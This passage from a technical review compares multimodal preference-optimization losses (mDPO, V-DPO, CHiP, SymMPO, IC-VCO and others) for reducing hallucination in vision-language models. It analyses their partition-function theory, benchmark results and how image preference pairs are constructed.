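Adding more anchors to mDPO did not clearly improve it either. Wang and colleagues first added an anchor that pushes the reward of the rejected answer below zero. The MMHalBench score rose only from 2.96 to 2.98, and the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object rose from 27.0 to 29.3 percent. When they also added an anchor that pushes down the chosen answer's reward with the rejected image, the score fell to 2.85 and the share rose to 34.7 percent.

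### V-DPO: rewarding the difference that the image makes

Instead of comparing two images, a loss can compare the model's behaviour with and without an image. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, adapted this idea from classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes image generators follow a prompt more closely by contrasting their predictions with and without the prompt. They add a term to the objective from which DPO is derived:

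$$\mathbb{E}\,r(m,q,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid m,q)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

The added term grows as the answers with the image move away from the answers without it, and α sets its weight. In practice, Xie and colleagues feed the model zeros in place of the image to get π(y | q). Treating that distribution as fixed and solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

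$$r(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}$$

plus a term that depends only on the input. The minus sign looks backwards, but it raises the target. When the model separates the chosen answer from the rejected one by using the image, only part of that separation counts towards the margin, so the loss keeps pushing for longer.

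The guidance is weaker than it looks in the objective, because Xie and colleagues block gradients through the α term to keep training stable. Each step on a given pair therefore pushes the model's probabilities in the same direction as ordinary DPO does, and the guidance changes only the pair's weight.

The V-DPO paper compares DPO with V-DPO by training LLaVA-v1.5-7B with each method on two datasets of 5,000 pairs each. One dataset was synthetic and included image pairs as well as answer pairs. In one image pair, the edited photograph shows a couple cutting a pile of rocks instead of a cake. On this dataset, V-DPO raised the MMHalBench score from DPO's 2.12 to 2.36 and lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 33.6 to 30.8 percent. The DPO model also trained on the image pairs, so this comparison isolates the effect of V-DPO's guidance. On RLHF-V, which has human-corrected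 answers but no image pairs, V-DPO raised the MMHalBench score only from DPO's 2.08 to 2.16, and the AMBER rate stayed at 27.3 percent.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much training increased the log-probability of accurate answers relative to hallucinated ones. Ordinary DPO widened this gap by 18.54 with the image and by 7.58 without it, which is further evidence that DPO learns preferences from the text. V-DPO widened it by 19.17 with the image and 6.35 without it, which they take as evidence of less reliance on language priors. But they also plotted the log-ratio between the probabilities with and without the image, which measures the image's contribution directly, and it shifted by almost the same amount for DPO (11.25) and V-DPO (11.10).

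Deng and colleagues found little benefit from these methods when they reran the training with two 7B models and two datasets. V-DPO's average score was within 0.25 points of DPO's in all four comparisons, and slightly below it in two. mDPO scored higher than DPO in all four, by between 0.16 and 1.62 points. Its lead was smallest when LLaVA-OneVision was trained with carefully edited images, where DPO was already doing well.

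### CHiP: adding segments and tokens

A long image description may contain a single wrong word, but the response-pair loss scores the description as a whole. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, therefore combine the response-pair and input-pair losses with two finer comparisons of the text. The segment-level loss gives extra weight to the parts in which the chosen and rejected answers differ. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with

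$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{seg}}(y\mid m,q)=\frac{1}{|y|+\gamma|y_c|}\left(\sum_{y_i\in y}\log p(y_i)+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i)\right)$$

where y_c is the set of changed tokens, |y| and |y_c| are the numbers of tokens, and each p(y_i) depends on the image, the question and the preceding tokens. In a 100-token description with five changed tokens, setting γ = 1 raises the share of the total weight on those five from 5 percent to 9.5 percent. The token-level term compares how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model at each token of the two answers. CHiP has no reward anchor.

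Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 RLHF-V pairs. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object was 14.1 percent before training, 11.0 percent after DPO and 4.9 percent after CHiP. As in mDPO's ablation, the parts helped more in combination. Adding only the input-pair loss to DPO reduced the rate to 9.8 percent, a difference of about four descriptions in a test of 300. Adding only the segment and token terms reduced it to 9.2 percent, and adding the input-pair loss to those terms reduced it by another 4.3 points.

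Some of CHiP's gain may also come from descriptions that mention fewer objects. On AMBER, ordinary DPO reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 48.6 to 38.9 percent without losing any object coverage. CHiP reduced the share to 24.5 percent, but with a comparatively small loss of coverage, from DPO's 61.0 percent to 57.8 percent.

In a human comparison on MMHalBench, experts preferred CHiP on 24 percent of questions (23) and rated it equal to DPO on 63.5 percent, which leaves 12.5 percent (12) for DPO. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 percent of the time, so the human evidence for CHiP is suggestive but not strong.

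Fu and colleagues also tried training the vision encoder, which preference training usually leaves frozen. When they unfroze it, ordinary DPO improved slightly on Object HalBench, but CHiP got worse, with its MMHalBench score falling from 2.89 to 2.68. Including an image comparison in the loss evidently does not guarantee that training the encoder will improve it.

### Finer and broader input comparisons

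MFPO, a method from Jiang and colleagues, creates the rejected image by adding noise only to the regions that matter most. It extracts keywords from the preference data, ranks them by importance, and finds the matching regions with a segmentation model. If the answer mentions two dogs, the rejected image may show the same scene with the dogs obscured. MFPO trains on easy examples before hard ones and includes an anchor of the same form as mDPO's.

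Its image loss, as printed, isn't quite the input-pair loss. It applies σ to each reward separately, which in the notation used for mDPO gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma(a)+\log\sigma(c)$$

This loss can fall without limit as the answer becomes less likely with the noisy image. The downward push gets stronger as c falls, whereas in the input-pair loss it fades once the margin is large. The printed formula would therefore make the unhelpful shortcut more attractive. It may be a misprint, since Jiang and colleagues give ordinary DPO in its standard form elsewhere in the paper.

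With MFPO, LLaVA-v1.5-7B produced hallucinations in 22.5 percent of AMBER descriptions, compared with 36.4 percent for the starting model. Its object coverage rose from 51.0 to 55.7 percent, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. But Jiang and colleagues' figures for DPO and mDPO are nearly all identical to those Wang and colleagues published for their own training runs. The comparison of MFPO with these methods therefore mixes the effect of the loss with differences in training data and procedure, and it can't show that noise on selected regions works better than cropping.

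JoMPO extends the comparison from two images to several, ranking them for the same answer, and MCM-DPO adds pairs that differ in the text surrounding the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that input comparisons could help wherever DPO ignores one part of a longer input, which would include a video's soundtrack.

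## Does comparing across inputs still follow from the theory?

The response-pair loss follows from the RLHF objective because both answers share an input, so the partition function Z cancels. The input-pair loss uses the same formula to compare two images. Liu and colleagues (SymMPO) and Deng and colleagues (IC-VCO) argue that the derivation then fails because Z no longer cancels, and both groups replace the image comparison with one in which it does. Their algebra is correct, but it is less clear that leaving out the Z term does much harm, or that the usual input-pair loss has no other justification.

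### The term that remains

The objection runs as follows:

1. In DPO, the reward of an answer is β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z.
2. Z depends on the image, because it sums over answers whose rewards and reference-model probabilities depend on the image.
3. The input-pair loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to two images. The probability of preferring the answer y with m_w to the same answer with m_l is σ of the difference between the two rewards.
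4. Substituting the formula for the reward gives

$$\sigma\!\left(u+\beta\log\frac{Z(m_w,q)}{Z(m_l,q)}\right)$$

where u is the margin in the usual input-pair loss. The usual loss contains only σ(u), so it has dropped a term.

Wang and colleagues introduce DPO with a partition function Z(q) that depends only on the question. This term would cancel in a comparison between two images, but in a multimodal model the partition function sums over answers to a particular image, so it also depends on the image and need not cancel. Researchers have continued to use the usual loss since this objection appeared. For example, *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also holds the answer fixed and varies only the image.

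Liu and colleagues work out how the dropped term, called the offset here and written Δ, affects a gradient step. A step on a given pair pushes the model's probabilities in the same direction with or without the offset. Only the gradient weight changes, from σ(−u) to σ(−(u + Δ)). At the start of training u is zero, so the usual weight is 0.5 for every pair. With the offset, it would be 0.119 for Δ = 2 and 0.881 for Δ = −2. The usual loss therefore gives too much weight to pairs in which the chosen image has the larger Z, and too little to pairs in which the rejected image does.

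The two papers disagree about whether the offset changes during training. Liu and colleagues treat it as a constant, because Z depends only on the reference model and the reward. Deng and colleagues say that it depends on the model in training, because DPO defines the reward through that model. The first description is right if r is a fixed reward, such as the average judgement of a group of people. But the second doesn't follow from DPO's formula for the reward. Substituting that formula into the definition of Z gives

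$$Z(m,q)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}\,Z(m,q)=Z(m,q)$$

which holds for any Z. The trained model's probabilities do not determine the offset at all, so the exact loss needs a separate estimate of it. Richemond and colleagues train such an estimate for text models. Their method, DRO, fits a second function to predict β log Z for each prompt, using answers with numerical ratings. Neither SymMPO nor IC-VCO tries this.

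### A case in which the order reverses

Neither paper works through an example, but an invented one shows what can go wrong. Suppose that β = 1 and that the only possible answers are "a dog" and "a cat", to which the reference model assigns equal probability for every image. Image A shows a dog with a cat half hidden behind it. Image B shows a wolf, so "a dog" is close but wrong, and "a cat" is badly wrong.

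| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of "a dog" | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of "a cat" | 0 | −2 |
| Z | 1.859 | 0.568 |
| Optimal probability of "a dog" | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Log-ratio of "a dog" at the optimum | 0.380 | 0.566 |

"A dog" earns a higher reward with image A (the dog) than with image B (the wolf), but the optimal model gives it a higher log-ratio with image B. The log-ratio depends on how much an answer's reward exceeds its competitor's, and that margin is 2 for image B and 1 for image A.

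Suppose people compare "a dog" for image A with "a dog" for image B, and prefer the first 73 percent of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1. At the optimum, u is 0.380 − 0.566 = −0.186 and the offset is 1.186. They sum to 1, which minimizes the exact loss. The usual loss has no offset, so it reaches its minimum only when u is 1. That would require "a dog" to be e times as probable for image A as for image B, which limits its probability for the wolf to 37 percent. The model would then output "a cat" for the wolf more often than "a dog", although "a cat" is the worse answer. In mDPO, the response-pair loss and the anchor might prevent this, but the input-pair loss would push the model towards it.

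### Reward relative to the alternatives

There is a possible reply, which neither paper considers. Rearranging the formula for the reward, as Richemond and colleagues do for text, gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}=r(m,q,y)-V(m,q),\qquad V(m,q)=\beta\log Z(m,q)$$

V is a kind of average reward over the reference model's answers to that image, with extra weight on the best ones. So the implicit reward at the optimum is the reward minus a baseline for the image. In the example, V is 0.620 for image A and −0.566 for image B.

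The usual loss is therefore exact if the label on an image pair instead means that the answer is better, relative to the alternatives, for m_w than for m_l. With this meaning, people should prefer image B in the example, and the optimal model does have the higher log-ratio for B. This meaning also fits what a model that only writes answers can learn. The overall quality of the answers to an image doesn't affect which one the model should give, so a label about absolute reward contains information that the model can't use. This reply is an inference from the formula, and it holds only if the labels have this meaning.

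Research on robot control provides some theoretical support. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the claim that people judge behaviour by regret, or how far it falls short of the best behaviour available. If a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, two clips in which it fails both have a total reward of zero. People would presumably still prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal, and that clip has lower regret. In the paper's framework, the negative regret of an action, called its advantage, is proportional to the log-probability of the action under the optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues can therefore write the loss in terms of log-probabilities with no partition function, even for clips that start in different states. They prove that this loss recovers the optimal policy, given unlimited preferences that follow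 the regret model.

Hejna and colleagues describe DPO as a special case in which both clips are single actions from the same state. If the answer counts as the action and the image and question as the state, the input-pair loss looks like a case with single actions from different states. This interpretation goes beyond their paper. Their main derivation also has no reference model, although they say it extends easily to one.

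It is less certain that people judge by regret. Most of the experiments in *Contrastive Preference Learning* used labels computed from regret, so they could not test this. Four smaller experiments used 100 or 500 real human preferences about simulated robots. The regret-based method scored far higher than two methods that learn a reward first on one dataset (109 against 89 and 87), far lower on another (48 against 72 and 77), and close to the better of the two on the other datasets. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the low score arose because one person had labelled that dataset's clips by fixed rules.

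### How people compare answers to different questions

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. They collected preferences between answers to different text instructions. Annotators, both people and ChatGPT, saw two instructions with one answer each and chose the answer that better served its own instruction. The same answers also had ordinary preference labels, which came from comparing each with another answer to the same instruction.

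When both answers had won their ordinary comparison, or both had lost it, annotators still expressed a preference 71 percent of the time. People can evidently compare answers across inputs, and these comparisons capture information that ordinary labels miss. Other results fit the reply less well. If annotators judged each answer relative to its alternatives, an answer that had won its ordinary comparison should usually beat one that had lost. The previous winner did not win in 48 percent of such cases, with annotators preferring the previous loser in 19 percent and calling a tie in 28 percent.

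These figures don't refute the reply. When annotators had a preference, they chose the previous winner nearly three times out of four. An ordinary label also compares an answer with only one alternative, which may have been unusually good or bad. Human annotators agreed with one another only 62 to 69 percent of the time on comparisons across instructions. But the annotators did not see the alternatives, and their instructions stressed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, so they may well have judged absolute quality. The results suggest that a label across inputs mixes the two meanings.

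Bansal and colleagues also propose a loss for such comparisons, called JPO. It uses the joint probability of an instruction I and its answer R in place of the probability of the answer given the instruction. The logarithm of the joint probability is log p(R | I) + log p(I), so the margin gains a correction:

$$\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(I_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(I_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(I_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(I_l)}$$

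If the two instructions are the same, the correction is zero and JPO reduces to DPO. If they differ, the correction is the missing offset, although Bansal and colleagues do not present it that way. Suppose the optimal joint distribution is the reference distribution times exp(r/β), divided by a single constant for all instructions and answers. Summing over the answers gives p\*(I) = p_ref(I) Z(I)/constant, so at the optimum the correction equals β log[Z(I_w)/Z(I_l)].

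After JPO training only on comparisons between different instructions, Mistral-7B beat the reference summaries in 71.7 percent of cases, with ChatGPT as the judge, compared with 67.7 percent after DPO on ordinary comparisons. But a model like LLaVA can't apply the same correction to images, because it takes an image as context and assigns it no probability.

In multimodal training, usually nobody judges the image pairs. Wang and colleagues crop a photograph and assume that the answer fits the original better. This label is right under both readings if the change makes the answer false and a different answer true, such as when a crop removes one of two dogs. The readings can disagree if heavy noise makes every specific answer about equally bad. "Two dogs" then gets a lower reward than it did with the original image, but it may be no worse relative to the reference model's other likely answers.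 The reply therefore works best for rejected images that contradict the answer, and least well for images that only destroy information.

### Two images and two answers

The repairs use a second image that has its own correct answer. For example, the first photograph might show two dogs and the second three. If s_ij is the implicit reward of answer j with image i, then s_12 is the reward of "three dogs" with the two-dog photograph.

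S-VCO, a 2025 method, uses this material to compare images in both directions. As Deng and colleagues state its loss, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-VCO}}=-\log\sigma(s_{11}-s_{21})-\log\sigma(s_{22}-s_{12})$$

Each answer should be more likely with its own photograph than with the other one. The photographs still differ within each comparison, so the partition functions do not cancel.

SymMPO instead compares the two answers under each photograph:

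$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(s_{11}-s_{12})-\log\sigma(s_{22}-s_{21})$$

Each comparison now has a single input, so Z cancels as in ordinary DPO. According to Liu and colleagues, this grouping also lets the model learn which answer is right for the second image, which the usual image comparison does not. However, SymMPO needs a correct answer for every second image, and in their tests it lost its advantage over mDPO when the second image was completely black.

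Both losses use the same four implicit rewards, and their margins have the same total:

$$(s_{11}-s_{21})+(s_{22}-s_{12})=(s_{11}-s_{12})+(s_{22}-s_{21})$$

If V_1 and V_2 are the baselines for the two images, the exact version of S-VCO would add V_1 − V_2 to its first margin and V_2 − V_1 to its second. These offsets cancel when the margins are added, but not in S-VCO, which applies a separate sigmoid to each margin. A loss that applied one sigmoid to the sum of the margins would not need Z under either grouping.

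The grouping matters even apart from Z. The two hypothetical models in this table have the same total margin, but the losses rank them in opposite orders.

| Implicit reward or loss | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| "Two dogs", two-dog photograph | 3 | 3 |
| "Three dogs", two-dog photograph | 2 | −1 |
| "Two dogs", three-dog photograph | −1 | 2 |
| "Three dogs", three-dog photograph | 0 | 0 |
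| SymMPO margins | 1 and 1 | 4 and −2 |
| S-VCO margins | 4 and −2 | 1 and 1 |
| SymMPO pair loss | 0.627 | 2.145 |
| S-VCO loss | 2.145 | 0.627 |

Training has moved model P towards the right answer for both photographs. It has moved model Q towards "two dogs" for both, which is wrong for the second, yet Q has the lower S-VCO loss.

*PEA-DPO* (2026) defines an image's contribution to an answer as the log of the ratio between the answer's probability with the image and its probability without it. The gap between two answers' log-probabilities given the image is then the gap in the image's contributions plus the gap that the model would show from the text alone. S-VCO has the same answer on both sides of each comparison, so the text part cancels, and the loss neither rewards nor penalises a general preference for "two dogs". In SymMPO the answers swap roles between the two comparisons, so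 a preference from text raises one margin and lowers the other. A model cannot lower the loss on these mirrored pairs without using the image.

### Margin consistency, and what each term of SymMPO adds

SymMPO also penalises a difference between its two margins. Liu and colleagues reason that the two images are nearly identical, so the model should prefer the right answer about equally strongly for both. The penalty is the squared difference between the margins, which the printed formula measures in log-ratios without the factor β. For model Q with β = 0.1, the log-ratio margins are 40 and −20, so the penalty is 3,600. Its weight is only 0.0001, so it adds 0.36 to the loss. In DPO's terms, the penalty assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

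The full loss is the sum of the ordinary response-pair loss (weight 1), the pair loss (weight 0.5), the consistency penalty, and an anchor for each image's correct answer. Liu and colleagues removed the two new terms in turn and retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first column shows their DPO run on the same data.

| Measure | DPO | Full SymMPO | Without pair loss | Without margin consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
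| MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | 2.44 | 2.89 | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| MMHalBench answers with a hallucination (%) | 49.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object (%) | 12.9 | 19.5 | 18.1 | 21.1 |
| AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) | 71.3 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| HallusionBench accuracy (%) | 40.2 | 44.3 | 43.2 | 44.5 |

The pair loss fixes the theoretical problem, but it seems to do little by itself. A model trained with the pair loss and the anchors but without margin consistency scored slightly worse than DPO on MMHalBench. On AMBER, the model without the pair loss kept nearly all of SymMPO's lead over DPO. Removing the pair loss also slightly reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object. The two new terms together did produce the best MMHalBench score, but that test is small, and it would be surprising if margin consistency, a penalty with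 such a small weight, mattered more than the pair loss.

### IC-VCO: both images in one context

IC-VCO, by Deng and colleagues, gives the model both images in random order and adds an instruction to the question, such as "respond based on the first image". The loss then compares the correct answers to the two images as responses to this combined input. If the instruction refers to the two-dog photograph, "two dogs" is the chosen answer and "three dogs" is the rejected one, and the labels are reversed if it refers to the other photograph. Z cancels because both answers in a comparison share their images and instruction.

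People usually ask about one image at a time, so IC-VCO also trains on single images with the response-pair loss. A third term, which Deng and colleagues call visual contrast distillation, connects the two settings. Let p_multi be the probability σ(margin) that the model assigns to the correct preference when it has both images, and p_single the same probability when it has only one. The term is

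$$-\,p_{\text{multi}}\log p_{\text{single}}-(1-p_{\text{multi}})\log(1-p_{\text{single}})$$

and it is lowest when p_single equals p_multi. If p_multi is 0.9 and p_single is 0.6, the term is 0.551, and it falls to 0.325 as p_single rises to 0.9. It applies only when p_multi is above 0.5 and above p_single, so the two-image case never teaches a wrong preference or makes a confident single-image preference weaker. Gradients flow only through p_single. The total loss for one image is

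$$\tfrac12\big[0.75\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}+\text{anchor})+1.75\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}+\text{anchor})+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}\big]$$

and training adds the same expression for the other image. When the second image is an edited copy of the first, the single-image comparison counts only the words that describe the edited detail.

During training, the model ranked the answers correctly more often with both images than with one, so distilling from the two-image case could help. The measured benefit is small, however. Removing the distillation term lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B's average over five benchmarks from 63.35 to 63.04, and removing the two conditions on when the term applies lowered it to 63.22. Deng and colleagues also found that, near the end of training, the two-image preference was 8.4 points more accurate when the target image came second. Very little of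 this position effect carried over to the single-image preference, where the difference was 0.6 points.

### What the mismatch experiment can show

Deng and colleagues could not measure the offset directly, so they tested it indirectly by training the same model with single images, once with a loss that compares answers and once with a loss that compares images. The model trained to compare images scored 1.97 points lower on average when image generators made the second images from text, and 0.56 points lower when the second images were edited copies of the originals. They attribute the gap to the partition functions.

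But changing the grouping affects more than Z. A loss that only compares images does not penalise a general preference for one answer, as seen with model Q. The loss can also fall if the model learns to recognise generated images by their style and makes every answer about them less likely. Edited images are much closer to the originals than generated ones are, with an average similarity of 94.7 against 72.9 on a CLIP-based scale. The smaller gap with edited images therefore fits both the explanation from style and the explanation from Z, because similar images should also have similar partition functions.

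A second experiment reduces the problem of style. Deng and colleagues kept both images in the context and compared the same answer under two instructions, "first image" and "second image". The partition functions still differ, but both sides of the comparison include the same images. This version also did worse than comparing answers, though by less than in the single-image experiment, so style can't explain the whole effect. The result still doesn't isolate the effect of the partition functions, because this loss also ignores a general preference for one answer.

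The experiment also replaces the response-pair loss with the image comparison, whereas mDPO adds the comparison to that loss. Adding it usually helps despite the missing offset, as the retraining results for mDPO showed. S-VCO has the same mismatch in both of its comparisons, and it also beat DPO in all four tests that Deng and colleagues ran, by 0.26 to 1.03 points.

Removing the mismatch did not reliably improve results either. In the same four tests, mDPO and SymMPO scored within 0.2 points of each other, and each won two. S-VCO scored lower than SymMPO on one model and higher on the other. Deng and colleagues ran SymMPO without its ordinary response-pair term to avoid needing extra rejected answers, so these results may understate how well the full method performs. IC-VCO did best overall, but it differs from the other methods in its two-image training and distillation as well as in its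 theory.

To isolate the effect of the offset, researchers would have to keep the image comparison and change only how Z is treated. They could, for example, estimate V for each image with a second network, as DRO does for text prompts, and train otherwise identical models with and without the estimated offset. If the objection matters in practice, the correction should help most on pairs whose images have very different baselines.

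## How the preference pairs are built

Most methods label an image pair according to how the second image was made. For example, they may assume that an answer fits a cropped photograph less well than the original. This takes little work, but the assumption is sometimes false, and even a correct label can train the model to do the wrong thing.

### What a valid pair needs

If the answer is "two dogs", the images in a valid pair differ only in the number of dogs, and the answer fits the rejected image less well than the chosen one. A rejected image or answer that differs from the chosen one only in the relevant detail is called a hard negative.

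If a crop removes a strip of lawn but leaves both dogs in view, "two dogs" is just as accurate as before, so the label is wrong. The input-pair loss still lowers the probability of a correct answer. Editing an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a collar, causes the same problem.

With heavy noise, the label is usually right but too easy to predict. If every rejected image is noisy and no chosen image is, the model can use the shortcut described earlier for damaged images and predict the label without counting the dogs.

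Wrong labels also make a model more likely to learn such shortcuts. Suppose a fifth of the crops in a dataset still show both dogs. A model that counts correctly might reach a margin of 2 on the valid pairs, but its margin on the others should be 0, because the answer fits both images equally well. Its average loss is 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.240. A model that only recognises crops can reach a margin of 2 on every pair, for a loss of 0.127, so training would favour it over the model that counts.

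One remedy is to use each image in both roles, as S-VCO does. Making every answer less likely for one photograph then helps on one pair and hurts on the other. However, existing datasets often lack the correct answer that the second image needs. Deng and colleagues had a vision-language model check 100 pairs from MIA-DPO, a method that adds unrelated images to the input as distractors. Only 21 pairs worked in both directions. (MIA-DPO trains models to ignore the added images, so it never needed pairs that did.)

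### Crops, noise and blank inputs

Liu and colleagues, who developed SymMPO, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with five kinds of second image:

- completely black images
- random crops with half the original width and height
- originals with Gaussian noise added (standard deviation 0.8)
- synthetic images, which an image generator made from LLaVA's captions of the originals
- similar photographs from the same dataset

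Liu and colleagues ran both SymMPO and mDPO with each kind of image. The similar, noisy and synthetic images gave better results than the black and cropped ones on Object HalBench, MMHalBench and AMBER. They suggest that black images contain too little information and that crops may remove whatever the question is about. This explanation fits SymMPO, which needs a meaningful answer for the second image, but is less convincing for mDPO, which crops images to remove the evidence.

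Deng and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that cropping and noise give only weak gains. It supports the claim about cropping, but noise was among the better options.

The most detailed comparison of corruptions concerns an omni model. Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni so that its answers change when the modality the question is about is corrupted, and stay the same when the other modality is corrupted. Their preferred corruption is diffusion noise, which mixes the original input x₀ with random noise ε over many small steps:

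$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The coefficient ᾱ_t starts near 1 and falls as the number of steps t grows, so more steps leave less of the original. The table shows accuracy on AVHBench and on CMM's two kinds of question, where the right answer is "yes" if the object or sound is present and "no" if it is absent.

| Corrupted input | AVHBench (%) | CMM, present (%) | CMM, absent (%) |
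|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion noise, 10 steps | 72.72 | 86.3 | 84.9 |
| Diffusion noise, 50 steps | 76.92 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| Diffusion noise, 500 steps | 80.42 | 89.2 | 87.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 79.93 | 88.8 | 87.3 |
| A random other clip | 79.03 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| All zeros | 77.03 | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Both corruption terms switched off | 73.88 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Untrained model | 72.07 | 86.4 | 84.6 |

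After 10 steps of corruption, a clip still looks and sounds much like the original. Training then rewards the model for changing its answer even though the evidence for it is still there, as with a crop that still shows both dogs. This model barely beat the untrained one on AVHBench and did worse than the model trained without any corruption.

Strong noise worked well even though a model can easily detect it. Noise in the video should change the answer to a question about the picture but not the answer to a question about the sound. This may have helped, because the model can't just learn to give its answer a lower probability whenever the video is noisy. The result may not apply to mDPO, which lacks this safeguard.

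The AVHBench figures are averages over three tasks. One of them, judging whether the sound and picture belong together, doesn't test for hallucination and accounts for about 60 percent of the best version's gain over the untrained model.

### Retrieved and generated images

Liu and colleagues use CLIP to convert every image in their dataset to a vector, then pair each image with its nearest neighbour to get two similar photographs. Both are ordinary photographs, so a model can't infer the label from noise or a cropped edge.

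Similar photographs can still differ in many ways. In one published example, the question is "How do these people know each other?" The original shows two men and a woman at a table, and its neighbour shows two men, a woman and a child. This is fairly close to a hard negative. In another example, one forest has green foliage and layered rock, while the other has autumn leaves and a fallen log. The two answers differ in almost every detail, so the model could choose correctly from the season alone. A vague answer, such as "trees", would fit both forests and make the label wrong. The question must also make sense for both photographs, which similarity doesn't guarantee.

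The method for writing the answers has four steps. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger vision-language model, writes a detailed caption of the image. The model to be trained answers the question several times. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compares these answers with the caption and separates the claims that agree with it from those that don't. It then writes a good answer from the claims that agree and a bad answer from the others. This avoids checking each claim separately against the image, but a mistake in the caption can make DeepSeek-V3 treat a correct claim as a hallucination.

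An image generator can produce a second image from a text prompt, for example one with three dogs instead of two. Deng and colleagues object that a prompt can't specify every detail of the original photograph, so the background, lighting and style change along with the number of dogs.

### Editing a single detail

Deng and colleagues therefore edit the original photograph. They start from the images, questions and answers in the SymMPO dataset and process each example in four steps:

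1. **Plan one change.** QwenVL-Plus, a vision-language model, reads the example and proposes an edit to an object's existence, an attribute or a relation. If the rejected answer contains a specific false detail, the edit makes that detail true. Otherwise, the edit contradicts a detail in the chosen answer.
2. **Rewrite the answer.** The same model changes only the words of the chosen answer that the edit would make false. "Two dogs are lying on the grass" might become "Three dogs are lying on the grass".
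3. **Edit the image.** Qwen-Image-Edit carries out the plan. It works on square images, so the pipeline pads the photograph with white margins and removes them afterwards. Stretching the photograph would have altered every part of it.
4. **Verify the result.** QwenVL-Plus checks that the edit worked and that nothing else changed much. It corrects small errors in the rewritten answer and discards examples with larger problems.

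Rewriting the answer is as important as editing the image because it keeps the two answers nearly the same in length and style. Each answer is correct for one of the images, so the text alone doesn't show which is better.

About 91 percent of the examples remained, giving 19,453 pairs. Of these, 10,632 change an attribute, 7,993 change whether something exists, and only 828 change a relation, such as which object is on top of another. The edited images' high CLIP similarity to the originals (94.72 on average, against 72.88 for synthetic images) shows that the edits preserve most of the scene. It doesn't show that they are correct, since an edit that changed nothing would score even higher. The evidence for correctness comes from the verification step, but the same model plans and verifies each edit, so if it misreads a photograph when planning, it may misread it again when checking.

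Deng and colleagues trained two 7B models with six methods, using either the synthetic or the edited pairs. The table gives the average score over five tests.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
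| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

The edited pairs gave a higher average than the synthetic pairs in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.08 and 1.23 points. On LLaVA-OneVision, they also narrowed the spread of scores among the five older methods from 1.03 points to 0.26. For that model, choosing better data mattered about as much as choosing a better loss. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the differences between methods remained.

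These gains come partly from the text. The edited pairs also have rewritten answers, and the loss focuses on the words that changed. Removing this focus from IC-VCO lowered its average on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave from 63.35 to 63.10, a drop of about half the gain from the edited pairs. Isolating the effect of the images would require training on synthetic and edited images with the same answers and the same focus on changed words.

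The averages also hide losses on some kinds of question. Accuracy on AMBER's questions about object existence rose in all twelve comparisons, by up to 6.4 points. But on its questions about relations, all six methods did worse with the edited pairs on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. IC-VCO fell from 75.56 to 70.47 percent, below the untrained model's 74.51. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset has too few edits to relations. That may be part of the reason, but accuracy on attribute questions also fell for all six methods on LLaVA-OneVision, even though attributes make up more than half of the edits.

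During training, the models ranked the edited pairs correctly less often than the synthetic ones. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the edited pairs are hard negatives, but incorrect labels would also lower the ranking accuracy.

### Pairs for sound and video

Preference pairs for omni models need to separate what the picture shows from what the soundtrack contains. If one model described both at once, it might write that a dog was barking just because a dog was visible, and the training data would then contain the hallucination that training is meant to remove.

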